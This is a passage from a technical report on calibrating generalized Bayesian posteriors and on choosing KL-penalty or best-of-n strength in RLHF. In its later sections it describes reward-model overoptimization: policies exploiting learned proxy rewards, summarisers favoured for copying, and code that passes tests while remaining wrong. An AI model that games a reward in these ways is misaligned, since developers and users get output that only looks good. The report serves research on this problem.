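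F(x) = η² · Δ(x), with Δ(x) = ∫ prior(θ) · [ ∂/∂θ log f(x; θ) ]² dθ.

Setting the expected gains equal and solving for η gives the rule:

η = √( E_model[Δ(x)] / E_true[Δ(x)] ).

Both expectations are unknown. For the plug-in estimate, Holmes and Walker use the maximum-likelihood fit θ̂ in place of the best-fitting member and the N observed points in place of the true process:

η̂ = √( E_θ̂[Δ(x)] / ( (1/N) Σ Δ(xᵢ) ) ).

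In the normal case, the slope of log f is x − θ. Take a normal prior centred on the true mean with standard deviation s. Averaging (x − θ)² over this prior gives the squared distance of x from the true mean, plus s². The squared distance averages 1 under the model and 4 in the real data, so

η = √( (1 + s²) / (4 + s²) ).

η is never below 0.5, and it gets that low only when s is close to zero. A prior with the wrong centre moves η closer to 1, because its squared error adds the same amount to the numerator and the denominator. The coverage figures below assume enough data that the prior no longer affects the posterior directly.

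| Source of η | η | Coverage of a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayes | 1 | 67% |
| Information matching, s = 10 | 0.985 | 68% |
| Information matching, s = 2 | 0.79 | 73% |
| Information matching, s = 1 | 0.63 | 78% |
| Information matching, s near 0 | 0.5 | 83% |
| Value that restores coverage | 0.25 | 95% |

The rule does not give 0.25 for two reasons. First, Fisher divergence grows with η², while the posterior's variance shrinks only with η, so even the narrowest prior gives the square root of the right answer. Second, the prior's spread adds s² to both expectations, which obscures the difference between 1 and 4. A vague prior, which many statisticians would consider cautious, therefore almost eliminates the correction.

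Holmes and Walker's own examples have the same problem. In one, they fit a Poisson model, which assumes that the variance equals the mean, to counts with mean 3.33 and variance 14.44. With their prior, the formula gives η ≈ 0.68, but matching the posterior's variance to the sampling variance of the average would require 3.33/14.44 ≈ 0.23. The formula moves η in the right direction, but not nearly far enough.

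### Matching a bootstrap

Lyddon, Holmes and Walker (2017), in *General Bayesian Updating and the Loss-Likelihood Bootstrap*, start from a distribution that already has the right spread and choose η to match it. They generate this distribution with a *bootstrap*, which estimates how much a result would vary between samples by repeatedly reweighting or resampling the one sample at hand. Theirs has three steps:

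1. Draw random positive weights for the N observations, adding up to one, with every such set of weights equally likely.
2. Find the θ that minimizes the weighted loss.
3. Repeat many times and collect the minimizers.

The procedure uses neither a prior nor η. In the normal case, each minimizer is a weighted average of the data, and with N = 100 the minimizers have an expected variance of 0.0392, very near the correct value of 4/100 = 0.04.

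In large samples, the spread depends on two quantities, both evaluated at the pseudo-true parameter. J is the expected second derivative of the loss, so it measures how sharply the expected loss curves. I is the expected square of the loss's first derivative, so it measures how much the loss's slope varies between observations. With several parameters, both are matrices. The bootstrap's covariance approaches the *sandwich* covariance, J⁻¹ I J⁻¹ / N, which is also the sampling covariance of the estimate that minimizes the loss. The generalized posterior's covariance approaches J⁻¹/(Nη), which does not depend on I. For log-loss with a correct model, I equals J and the two covariances match at η = 1.

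A single η can't make two matrices equal in general, so Lyddon and colleagues match one summary of them, the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the inverse covariance. This gives

η = tr( J I⁻¹ J ) / tr( J ).

The plug-in estimate replaces J and I with averages over the observed points, taken at the θ that minimizes the loss on the sample.

In the normal case, the loss is (x − θ)²/2. Its first derivative is θ − x, whose expected square at the true mean is I = 4, and its second derivative is J = 1. The rule therefore gives (1 × ¼ × 1)/1 = 0.25, exactly the value that restores coverage. The plug-in estimate is one divided by the sample variance, which tends to be somewhat too high in small samples. With ten observations, it would average about 0.36.

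The rule also handles a loss in arbitrary units. Lyddon and colleagues prove that if the loss is a constant multiple of a correct model's log-loss, the rule gives the η that cancels the constant. Holmes and Walker's rule does so only when the constant is 1, and it also needs a benchmark experiment in which the right η is known, which a general loss does not provide.

### Searching for the right coverage

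Syring and Martin (2015), in *Calibrating general posterior credible regions*, object that neither information matching nor SafeBayes guarantees that the reported uncertainty means anything. They make coverage itself the condition. If c(η; P) is the probability, over data sets from the true process P, that the 95% credible region contains the pseudo-true parameter, they want the η that solves

c(η; P) = 0.95.

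Since P is unknown, the plug-in version treats the observed sample as if it were the whole population. New data sets then come from resampling the observed points, and the fitted value θ̂ stands in for the pseudo-true parameter:

1. Draw B data sets of size N from the observed points, with replacement.
2. At the current η, compute the generalized posterior and its 95% region for each of them.
3. Let ĉ be the fraction of these regions that contain θ̂.
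4. If ĉ is close enough to 0.95, stop. Otherwise replace η with η + κ · (ĉ − 0.95) and go back to step 2. The step size κ shrinks over time; Syring and Martin use (t + 1)^(−0.51) at round t, counting from zero.

Suppose the sample standard deviation in the normal case is also 2. At η = 1, the regions contain θ̂ about 67% of the time, so the first update lowers η to 1 − 0.28 = 0.72. Coverage at 0.72 is about 75%, and the second update lowers η to about 0.58. The search converges where the posterior variance, 1/(Nη), equals the variance of the resampled averages, 4/N, which again gives η = 0.25.

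Lyddon's rule gives the same answer with one formula, but relies on large-sample approximations. In a median regression with 100 observations, Syring and Martin compared their search with a fixed η = 0.8 derived from such approximations. The fixed value gave slope intervals with 98% coverage, while the search gave 95% coverage with intervals about a tenth shorter.

The procedure takes a lot of computation because every update requires a new posterior for each resampled data set. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, also note that nobody has proved that the whole procedure gives the right coverage, although the theory behind its components is sound.

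### One η for several parameters

With more than one parameter, the posterior may be too narrow in one direction and too wide in another. Suppose the model assigns a variance of 1 to each of two independent measurements whose real variances are 4 and 0.25. The mean of the noisy measurement needs η = 0.25, and the mean of the precise one needs η = 4.

Lyddon's rule averages these two values and gives 2.125. This is worse than leaving η at 1, because coverage for the noisy measurement's mean falls from 67% to 50%, while coverage for the other mean is 99%. This happens because the rule uses the trace of the inverse covariance, which gives the most weight to the parameter that the data determine most precisely. Lyddon and colleagues say they chose the trace mainly because it is simple to compute.

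Syring and Martin's search, applied to a joint 95% region for both means, would choose η near 0.38. The region then covers both means 95% of the time, but the noisy mean's own 95% interval covers that mean only 89% of the time. The chosen η also depends on the coverage level, since a joint 50% region would need η ≈ 0.66. This dependence may be mild in practice, because in Syring and Martin's regression simulations an η tuned for 95% regions also worked for 80% and 90% intervals.

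They state that scaling can't correct a posterior that has the wrong shape. One of their examples estimates the mean and variance of a random process from pairs of observations, treating every pair as independent. This counts the same data many times, and their search selects η = 0.015. The calibrated posterior for the mean then matches the one from the full, correct likelihood, but the posterior for the variance is still a little too wide.

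### Wu and Martin's regressions

Wu and Martin compared SafeBayes with the three spread-based methods. They first tested the normal case, varying the ratio of assumed to actual variance. Lyddon's rule and the coverage search kept about 95% coverage throughout, but coverage under SafeBayes and information matching fell further below that level as the model got worse.

They then simulated linear regressions with four coefficients, 1,000 data sets per setting, and noise that depended on the first predictor. In the mildest setting, the noise had a standard deviation of 1 where that predictor was in its top 5%, 0.25 where it was in its bottom 5%, and 0.5 in between. In the most severe, these values were 1, 0.01 and 0.1. The regression model assumed one noise level everywhere. The table gives the average η, followed by the coverage of a 95% region for all the coefficients.

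| Method | Mild, N = 100 | Severe, N = 100 | Severe, N = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage search | 0.95 (95%) | 0.54 (98%) | 0.53 (95%) |
| SafeBayes | 0.92 (94%) | 0.75 (87%) | 0.78 (84%) |
| Information matching | 1.00 (93%) | 0.94 (80%) | 0.89 (81%) |
| Bootstrap matching (Lyddon) | 1.18 (89%) | 2.45 (38%) | 1.25 (69%) |

Lyddon's rule was perfect in the one-parameter case but performs worst here. The noisiest points have extreme values of the first predictor, so they strongly influence its slope and make some directions much less certain than others. As in the two-measurement example, the trace then gives more weight to the precise directions. Small-sample error in the estimate of I probably contributes too, since the average η halves when N increases from 100 to 400.

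Information matching barely moves η from 1, and it can move it in the wrong direction. Syring and Martin ran a similar regression with 50 observations, in which the noise grew with the size of the predictors. Their search chose an average η of 0.80 and SafeBayes chose 0.77, and both gave slope intervals with 92% to 94% coverage. Information matching chose an average of 1.29, and its coverage was 80% to 84%, below the 87% to 89% of ordinary Bayes.

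Wu and Martin found heavy-tailed noise much less harmful. They drew errors from Student t distributions, which produce more extreme values than the normal, with 5, 4 and 3 degrees of freedom (fewer means heavier tails). Three of the methods gave η between 0.86 and 1 and coverage of 94% to 97%. Lyddon's rule again gave values that were too large. With 3 degrees of freedom and 100 observations, its η averaged 1.69 and its coverage was 81%. Skewed errors and noise levels that varied independently of the predictors also caused little trouble. This makes sense because the regression estimates its noise variance from the data, and when the noise is unrelated to the predictors, that estimate already gives the coefficients about the right spread.

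The four methods had nearly identical squared errors within each setting. In the most severe setting with 100 observations, the mean squared error was 0.07 for all of them, even though η ranged from 0.54 to 2.45. With only four coefficients, the data outweighed the prior, so η changed the width of the posterior but hardly moved its centre.

### Cheaper and more flexible corrections

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 tackle the cost of the coverage search and the limits of a single η.

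Tanaka (2026), in *Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching*, replaces the resampling with a calculation from one set of posterior draws. The statistician first picks a single quantity g(θ) to calibrate, such as one coefficient. The *infinitesimal jackknife* works out how the posterior mean of g would respond to slightly more or less weight on each observation, and turns these responses into an estimate of how much that mean varies between samples. The response to observation i is −η · ξᵢ, where ξᵢ is the posterior covariance between g and the loss on that observation. With ξ̄ as the average of the ξᵢ, the estimated sampling variance is

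W = η² · Σ (ξᵢ − ξ̄)².

If U is the posterior variance of g, the new learning rate is η · U/W.

For a normal model with a flat prior, ξᵢ = −(xᵢ − x̄)/(Nη). The η² in W cancels, so W is the sample variance divided by N. Since U = 1/(Nη), the new learning rate is one divided by the sample variance. If the sample standard deviation is 2, one update from any starting value gives a learning rate of 0.25.

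The method needs two posterior fits, one to find η and one using that value. In Tanaka's simulations, the coverage search needed a median of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 fits, depending on the setting, and produced intervals of similar length. Coverage was generally near 95%, though somewhat low in quantile regression. A second update sometimes helped in small samples.

Tanaka's method also avoids second derivatives, which matters for piecewise linear losses. In quantile regression, for example, the second derivative of each observation's loss is zero wherever it exists, so averaging over the data gives no usable estimate of J. Lyddon and colleagues had already faced this problem with the support vector machine, a common classifier, and had to smooth the corner in its loss before applying their rule.

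Onizuka (2026), in *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence*, keeps the convenience of a formula but changes the summary. The method minimizes a Fisher divergence between two normal distributions, one with the sandwich covariance and one with the generalized posterior's covariance. A matrix M sets how much each direction counts, and the best learning rate is

η = tr( J M ) / tr( I M ).

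With one parameter, this formula equals Lyddon's rule. With several parameters and M set to the identity matrix, it never gives a larger value than Lyddon's rule. For the two measurements it gives 2/4.25 ≈ 0.47, which raises coverage for the noisy mean from 50% to 85%, still too low but with a much smaller error. Unlike the coverage search, the formula doesn't depend on a chosen coverage level. Tanaka shows that with another choice of M, it targets the same value as variance matching for a single quantity g, so the two methods differ mainly in what must be estimated.

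In *Location-Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors*, Tamano and Tomo (2025) correct the posterior draws instead of searching for the right η. They subtract a central estimate from each draw, multiply the difference by a matrix that turns the posterior's covariance into the sandwich covariance, and add a central estimate back. In the normal case, the multiplier is 2√η, which doubles each deviation at η = 1 and leaves it unchanged at η = 0.25, so the corrected draws have variance 4/N at both values. For the two measurements at η = 1, the multipliers are 2 and 0.5, and both intervals have the right coverage, which no single η could achieve.

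They prove that, in large samples, the corrected posterior is the same for every η in a fixed range above zero. When they tested the correction on a regression with clustered data, the coverage and width of the corrected intervals stayed stable as η varied over orders of magnitude, while the uncorrected intervals changed markedly. A statistician who can estimate the sandwich covariance well may therefore not need to choose η carefully for reporting uncertainty. The proof requires a loss that is smooth near its minimum.

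### When the centre is wrong

All these methods correct the spread around the pseudo-true parameter. Even Tamano and Tomo's shift only moves draws between estimates of the same target, and they note that if the loss includes a penalty, coverage refers to the penalized solution, shrinkage included. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (Pourmohamad, Richardson and Sansó, 2026) makes the same point about its own use of the coverage search, where the peak of the posterior targets the same quantile for every η. Leaving the target unchanged is harmless if the statistician wants to know the pseudo-true parameter, as in the normal case, but in a misspecified model that parameter may not be the quantity of interest.

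Wu and Martin illustrate this case with a logistic example. Doctors want to know how much a measurement, such as blood pressure, has to improve before patients feel better. Each patient has a measured improvement X and reports whether the treatment worked. The goal is to estimate the *minimum clinically important difference* θ, the threshold on X that best separates the patients who say yes from those who say no.

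The standard approach fits a logistic curve, a symmetric S-shape, to the probability of a yes and takes θ to be the point where the curve crosses one half. In the simulation, the real curve was not logistic. It rose steeply around X = 5, flattened out, and rose again around a second point at 7, 8 or 9. The further apart the two rises, the worse the logistic fit. With the second rise at 9, the true threshold is about 5.57, but the best-fitting logistic curve crosses one half somewhere else. These are the coverages of 95% intervals for the true threshold in that setting, over 500 simulated data sets:

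| Posterior and method | N = 100 | N = 200 | N = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, coverage search | 74% | 53% | 24% |
| Logistic, SafeBayes | 75% | 56% | 29% |
| Logistic, information matching | 73% | 50% | 23% |
| Logistic, bootstrap matching | 73% | 51% | 24% |
| Loss-based, coverage search | 97% | 96% | 96% |
| Loss-based, SafeBayes | 80% | 69% | 62% |

Every method fails with the logistic model, and more data make the failure worse because the intervals shrink around the wrong point. At N = 400, the estimates were typically off by about 0.5, but the intervals extended only about 0.35 on either side.

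The coverage search can't detect this because it checks whether its intervals contain θ̂, the threshold from the logistic fit to the original sample. They contain θ̂ at about the target rate, so the search tends to leave η near 1. A small enough η would widen the intervals enough to include the true threshold, but η would have to keep falling as N grew, and the fitted model can't be used to determine how small η must be.

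Wu and Martin fixed the problem by replacing the model with a generalized posterior built directly for θ. Its loss is 1 for each patient whose answer the threshold gets wrong and 0 otherwise. The θ with the lowest expected loss is, by definition, the threshold the doctors want, whatever the shape of the real curve. The posterior therefore concentrates around the right point, which makes calibrating its spread worthwhile.

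The spread still needed calibration. SafeBayes left η near 0.96 and its coverage was poor, while the coverage search chose 0.41, 0.31 and 0.23 for N = 100, 200 and 400. *Gibbs posterior inference on the minimum clinically important difference* (2015) similarly reports that an η shrinking in proportion to N^(−1/4) worked well for this problem. Wu and Martin could not apply information matching or Lyddon's rule because the loss jumps between 0 and 1 and so has no usable derivatives.

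That earlier paper also found that scaling did not affect the accuracy of the posterior mean, but Wu and Martin's results are mixed. With the second rise at 9 and N = 400, the mean squared error was 0.187 with the coverage search and 0.080 with SafeBayes. With the second rise at 7, the coverage search was more accurate, at 0.033 against 0.048. In a finite sample, η can therefore shift the posterior mean a little, for better or worse. The large correction came from the new loss, which Wu and Martin could compute because every simulated patient had reported whether the treatment worked.

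## How is the strength chosen when the true reward can be measured?

Developers who can measure the true reward, even at great expense, usually try several strengths and keep the one with the highest true reward. Published procedures differ in how they search and, most of all, in who or what provides the true reward measurements.

### A reward model in place of people

In 2022, Gao and colleagues studied how true reward changes with optimization strength. This would have taken a very large number of human ratings, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and defined its score as the true reward. They used this *gold* model to label 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the higher-scoring reply as better. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. Then they optimized a language model against each proxy and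 scored the results with the gold model.

As optimization went on, the gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let d = √KL, and set the base policy's gold score to zero. Two curves fitted the gold scores well:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. Roughly, a describes how fast the true reward grows at first, and b describes how fast the proxy's errors reduce it. Gao and colleagues call these constants α and β, but this report uses β for the KL coefficient. For reinforcement learning, they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that updates a model's weights in small steps.

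The evidence is stronger for the best-of-n curve, which was proposed from data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats) and then predicted the results at n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The other curve was chosen after all the data had been seen. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right very close to the base policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later extended this second curve to methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgments as the true reward, the curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

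### Where the curves peak

For best-of-n, the derivative of R is a − 2b·d, which is zero at

d* = a/(2b), where R = a²/(4b).

For reinforcement learning, the derivative is a − b·log d − b, which is zero at

d* = exp(a/b − 1), where R = b·d*.

The best KL divergence is the square of d*. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25, best-of-n peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 147 samples. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, reinforcement learning peaks at about 7.4 nats. The reinforcement learning peak is much more sensitive to the constants. If a/b rises by a quarter, the best KL divergence rises from 4 to 6.25 nats for best-of-n, but from 7.4 to 20 nats for reinforcement learning.

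On both curves, overshooting the peak loses more of the gain than undershooting it by the same factor. If x = d/d*, the fraction of the peak gain that remains is x(2 − x) for best-of-n and x(1 − log x) for reinforcement learning. A policy that stops at half of d* (a quarter of the nats) keeps 75% of the gain with best-of-n and 85% with reinforcement learning. A policy that goes to twice d* keeps none of the gain with best-of-n and 61% with reinforcement learning. A developer who is unsure of the peak by a factor of two should therefore prefer stronger regularization.

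For best-of-n, R/d is a straight line in d, so someone who trusts the shape of the curve needs to measure the true reward at only a few settings. Suppose raters find a gain of 0.64 at best-of-4 and 0.99 at best-of-64. The line through those two points gives a ≈ 1 and b ≈ 0.25, which puts the peak near n = 147. If the second measurement had been 0.95, the predicted peak would have been near n = 90. The peak is hard to locate because the curve is nearly flat around it, but that also means a moderate error in n loses little reward. Going from 64 samples to 147 adds only 0.01 to the gain.

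The best distance measured in one setting carries over to some others. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence against the same proxy, so a developer might tune the distance on the smaller policy. However, they compared only those two sizes. The distance does not carry over between methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a limit tuned on best-of-n would stop reinforcement learning too early. The best distance also changes when the proxy improves. Larger reward models and more preference data both led to higher gold scores.

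An imperfect proxy need not produce a peak at all. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of proxy reward then brings, on average,

Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

points of true reward. With equal variances this is half a point. The developer gets less than the proxy promised, but the true reward never falls, so more optimization is always better. The falling curves in their experiments must come from some other kind of error.

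### The KL penalty compared with early stopping

In most of their reinforcement learning runs, Gao and colleagues set β to zero and tracked the gold score as the policy moved away from the base policy. In a separate comparison of several values of β, the gold score depended only on that distance. A larger β made the policy settle closer to the base policy, which had the same effect on true reward as stopping an unpenalized run at the same distance.

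The penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance, as expected, but did not measurably improve the gold score, so it only widened the gap between the two.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to other training settings. PPO already discourages large moves away from a recent version of the policy, which also slows the drift from the base policy. They do not know why this built-in restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. Lambert contradicts their finding in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, claiming that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given distance, but he cites no experiment. If Gao and colleagues are right, a developer can train once without a penalty, save the policy at regular intervals, and measure the true reward of each saved version. This needs as many ratings as a search over β but only one training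 run.

Fresh labels can also move the peak. Suppose a developer splits a run into k equal stages and retrains the reward model on new human feedback before each one. Gao and colleagues assume that a and b stay the same and that the distances d add up across stages. Each stage covers d/k, so the total gain is

k · (d/k) · (a − b·log(d/k)) = d · (a − b·log d + b·log k).

Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at k · exp(a/b − 1), k times as far out and k times as high as before. The paper cautions that the peak can't keep growing for ever, because the curve does not hold at very short distances. It also does not test the assumptions.

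### Human ratings of InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested different values of β for InstructGPT, OpenAI's versions of GPT-3 tuned on human feedback. They trained a policy at each value and had people rate the replies on a seven-point scale. Ratings were best at a β of about 0.01 to 0.02, and poor at 0 and 2. The researchers used 0.02 for their main models.

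A search like this finds the best β for the quality that the raters judge, but the developer may care about other things too. Ouyang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made their models worse at some public benchmarks, including reading comprehension, and tried to fix this with a larger β. Even at β = 2, a hundred times their default, the benchmark scores did not fully recover, and the reward on held-out prompts dropped sharply. They got better results by mixing some of the original pretraining text into the training.

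The best β might also change with the raters' instructions, even for the same policies. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness first when labeling data to train the reward model, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A confident but invented answer could do well under the first instruction and badly under the second.

Ouyang and colleagues did use the proxy itself to select their supervised models, which had learned from human demonstrations before any reinforcement learning. They found that the reward model's score predicted human preferences better than the usual validation loss did. The score was more reliable at this stage because the models had not yet been optimized against it.

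### Holding the KL divergence at a target

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had met a practical problem with β a few years earlier. Training runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the base policy, which made them hard to compare. So they chose a target distance K in nats and let a controller adjust β during training:

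e = (KL − K)/K, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

Suppose the target is 10 nats. If the policy is at 11 nats, e is 0.1 and β goes up by 1%. At 15 nats, e would be 0.5, but the limit cuts it to 0.2 and β goes up by 2%. β therefore needs at least 35 updates to double. Their text-continuation experiments ran for about 2,000 batches, which was plenty of time for β to adjust.

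A target in nats has an advantage over a fixed coefficient because it does not depend on the scale of the reward. If the developer doubles every proxy score, the controller adjusts β to match. Ziegler and colleagues also normalized the reward to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy.

But the controller's formula gives no way to tell a good target from a bad one. Ziegler and colleagues used a target of 10 nats for cheerful text and 6 nats for vivid description. For summaries they went back to a fixed β of 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. When they optimized for positive sentiment, a larger distance increased the reward but made the text less natural, so someone still had to judge how much naturalness to give up.

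Later users of adaptive control had to make that judgment too. In *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024), the researchers searched for a starting β between 0.2 and 0.4 and discarded every run that ended above 20 nats, because in their experience such runs produced repetitive text that exploited the reward. The controller can also cause problems. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes a PPO run in which the proxy reward began to fall halfway through. The policy had drifted far from its starting point, and the growing penalty outweighed the reward.

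### HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues give an algorithm, *HedgeTune*, for finding the best n without a separate trial at each value. The developer needs a set of outputs from the base policy, each with both its proxy reward and its true reward. For best-of-n the steps are:

1. Replace each proxy reward with its percentile u among the sampled outputs.
2. For a candidate n, weight each output by n·uⁿ⁻¹, the density of percentiles that best-of-n would select.
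3. Multiply each output's true reward by this weight and by 1/n + log u, which measures how the log of the density changes as n grows.
4. Average the results. This estimates how fast the expected true reward changes with n.
5. Find the n at which the average is zero, by bisection or a similar method, and round it to a whole number.

In a made-up case, the true reward is u − u¹⁰⁰, where u is the proxy percentile on a scale from 0 to 1. The true reward closely follows u up to about the 95th percentile, then falls sharply to zero at u = 1. The average of uᵏ under best-of-n is n/(n + k), so the expected true reward is n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 100). Its derivative, 1/(n + 1)² − 100/(n + 100)², is zero at n = 10, where the expected true reward peaks.

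| n | Mean proxy percentile | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.09 |

HedgeTune also handles soft best-of-n and best-of-Poisson, with a different density for each. For the exact KL-regularized policy, the condition is especially simple. If λ = 1/β, the log-probability of an action changes with λ at the rate r(a) − E[r], so

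d/dλ E[true reward] = Cov(true reward, proxy reward),

where the covariance is taken under the tuned policy. Weaker regularization helps as long as the two rewards are still positively correlated among the outputs the policy now produces. In the example with three replies, suppose only the short answer B is right, with true reward 1 for B and 0 for A and C. The covariance is zero at β ≈ 1.12, where A and C are equally likely. The policy then gives the right answer 38% of the time, compared with 30% for the base policy and 27% at β = 0.5.

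Khalaf and colleagues first tested HedgeTune on 60,000 replies to a single prompt. They set the true reward equal to the proxy, except among the top-scoring replies, where they made it fall as the proxy rose. When the two rewards disagreed only in the top 5% of replies, soft best-of-n at the best λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

A more realistic test treated AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, as the true reward. The researchers trained small proxies on between 10,000 and 80,000 of its preferences, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong, and applied each proxy to 800 prompts with 12,600 replies each. Where the true reward peaked and then fell, they could find the best setting for all three sampling methods. Where the proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout, the best choice was λ = 0, which leaves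 the base policy unchanged.

That test used about ten million pairs of proxy and true rewards. HedgeTune may work with far fewer, but the outputs that matter most are rare. Best-of-1,000 takes 95% of its selections from the top 0.3% of the base policy's proxy scores, and only about 38 of 12,600 replies fall in that range. Khalaf and colleagues call the need for true rewards a main limitation and suggest getting them from another language model acting as a judge, or from a reward model that takes too much compute for everyday use.

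### When there is more than one peak

HedgeTune looks for the point where the derivative is zero, so it relies on there being only one. Khalaf and colleagues support this with a theorem about methods, including best-of-n and best-of-Poisson, that move steadily toward higher proxy percentiles as their strength increases. Under this theorem, if the true reward is bounded and non-negative, its expected value either moves in only one direction or has exactly one turning point, which may be a maximum or a minimum.

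The theorem is false as stated. Suppose the true reward is 1 for outputs between the 30th and 70th proxy percentiles, 1 again between the 99.9th and 99.99th, and 0 elsewhere. The expected true reward of best-of-n is then

0.7ⁿ − 0.3ⁿ + 0.9999ⁿ − 0.999ⁿ.

This is 0.40 at n = 2, 0.02 at n = 20 and 0.70 at n = 2,500, then falls towards zero. A developer who stopped at the first decline would miss the much higher second peak, and a root-finder could return the minimum between the two peaks.

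The error is in how the proof uses a *variation-diminishing* theorem. Under this theorem, averaging with certain densities can't increase the number of times a function changes sign. The function must stay fixed while the density changes, but the proof applies the theorem to the true reward multiplied by 1/n + log u, which itself changes with n.

For best-of-n, the conclusion does hold if the true reward rises to a single peak and then falls as the proxy percentile increases. For any level c, the true reward minus c then changes sign at most twice, first from negative to positive and then back. The same theorem applies here because this function does not depend on n, so the expected true reward can cross c at most once on the way up and once on the way down. Since this is true for every c, the expected true reward has no second peak as n increases.

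Khalaf and colleagues' first experiment satisfies this condition by design. In other settings, a developer would have to check it against true rewards. It is safer to use the same pairs to estimate the expected true reward at every n in the range of interest and pick the n with the highest estimate. This needs no extra labels and does not assume a single peak.

### Training recipes in 2025 and 2026

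The adaptive controller has largely gone out of use. Developers returned to a small fixed β or dropped the penalty, according to Lambert's lecture slides *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, which cite work up to June 2026. The widely used training library TRL has removed its adaptive controller, and open-instruct, another public codebase, uses a fixed β of 0.05.

Recipes without a penalty became common with *verifiable rewards*, where a program checks the output, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution. Lambert shows such a run on a 7-billion-parameter model with β = 0. The reward climbed over about a million training episodes, while the distance from the base policy rose and then fluctuated, a pattern he considers healthy. He thinks verifiable rewards are much less prone to overoptimization than learned reward models, so the penalty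 is less necessary.

Developers have also dropped the penalty for models that use tools over many steps. According to Lambert, GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up improvement, and the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 don't use one. He and his colleagues tested a small penalty in TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal. It made training collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so they chose β = 0.

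These developers still regularize, but they measure distance from the policy that generates the training examples rather than from the base policy. In long tasks, the generating policy can differ slightly from the one being trained because of delays and numerical differences between the two systems. Lambert reports that this mismatch now makes training unstable more than drift from the base policy does. Newer methods therefore ignore training signals from tokens on which the two policies disagree too much. This keeps the optimizer stable, but it does not limit how far the policy can eventually move from the base policy, so it offers little protection if the reward is wrong.

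### Which truth each procedure used

| Procedure | What it chooses | Source of truth |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | n or distance in nats | A larger reward model |
| Ouyang and colleagues | β | Human ratings |
| Ziegler and colleagues | β, once someone has set a target distance | None for β; the target needs one |
| Khalaf and colleagues | n, λ or the Poisson mean | A stronger reward model |
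| TMax, as Lambert describes it | β = 0 | The task reward and the stability of training |

Each source of truth also has errors. Gao and colleagues print the best-of-n answers to a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. At n = 10 the selected answer was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. At n = 30,000 it was a sentence about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, so the gold model scored a wrong answer above the right one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, so it can only give a lower bound on overoptimization.

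Human ratings have the same weakness. The summarization models that Ziegler and colleagues trained mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts, probably because copying is an easy way to be accurate and raters can check it quickly. Choosing β by these ratings would have favored copying.

When developers have a verifier, they usually train on the same signal they treat as the truth. This is reasonable for math problems with known answers, but riskier for software, where a program can pass every test and still be wrong in cases the tests don't cover. A search over β scored by those tests would not reveal such errors, because the same tests serve as both the proxy reward and the measure of truth.

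## What happens when the statistical criteria see only the proxy?

A developer who can't measure the true reward can still run the statistical methods by replacing the outcomes they need with a substitute, most obviously the reward model's own scores or the human comparisons it was trained on. The methods still produce a result with either one, but that result seldom indicates which β to choose.

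### Scoring replies with the proxy

Predictive validation compares settings on outcomes not used for fitting. For a policy, the nearest equivalent is to sample fresh replies at each optimization strength λ = 1/β, score them with the reward model, and keep the λ with the highest average score. This procedure always selects the largest λ tested.

The proof is short. The log-probability of reply a changes with λ at the rate r(a) − E_λ[r], where E_λ is the average under the tuned policy π_λ, so

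d/dλ E_λ[r] = Σ r(a) · π_λ(a) · ( r(a) − E_λ[r] ) = E_λ[r²] − (E_λ[r])² = Var_λ(r).

HedgeTune looks for the point where the covariance between true and proxy reward is zero. If the proxy also stands in for the true reward, this covariance becomes the proxy's variance, which is never negative and is zero only if all the replies the base policy can give have the same score.

In the example with three replies, the variance is 0.58 at β = 2, 0.39 at β = 0.5 and about 0.0001 at β = 0.1. The average score flattens but never falls. The flattening isn't a reason to stop, because it only shows that the chatbot already gives the long, confident reply C almost every time. Best-of-n behaves the same way, since its mean proxy percentile, n/(n + 1), rises with every extra sample. Scoring more replies doesn't help either, because the formula already covers every possible reply and so has no sampling error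 to remove.

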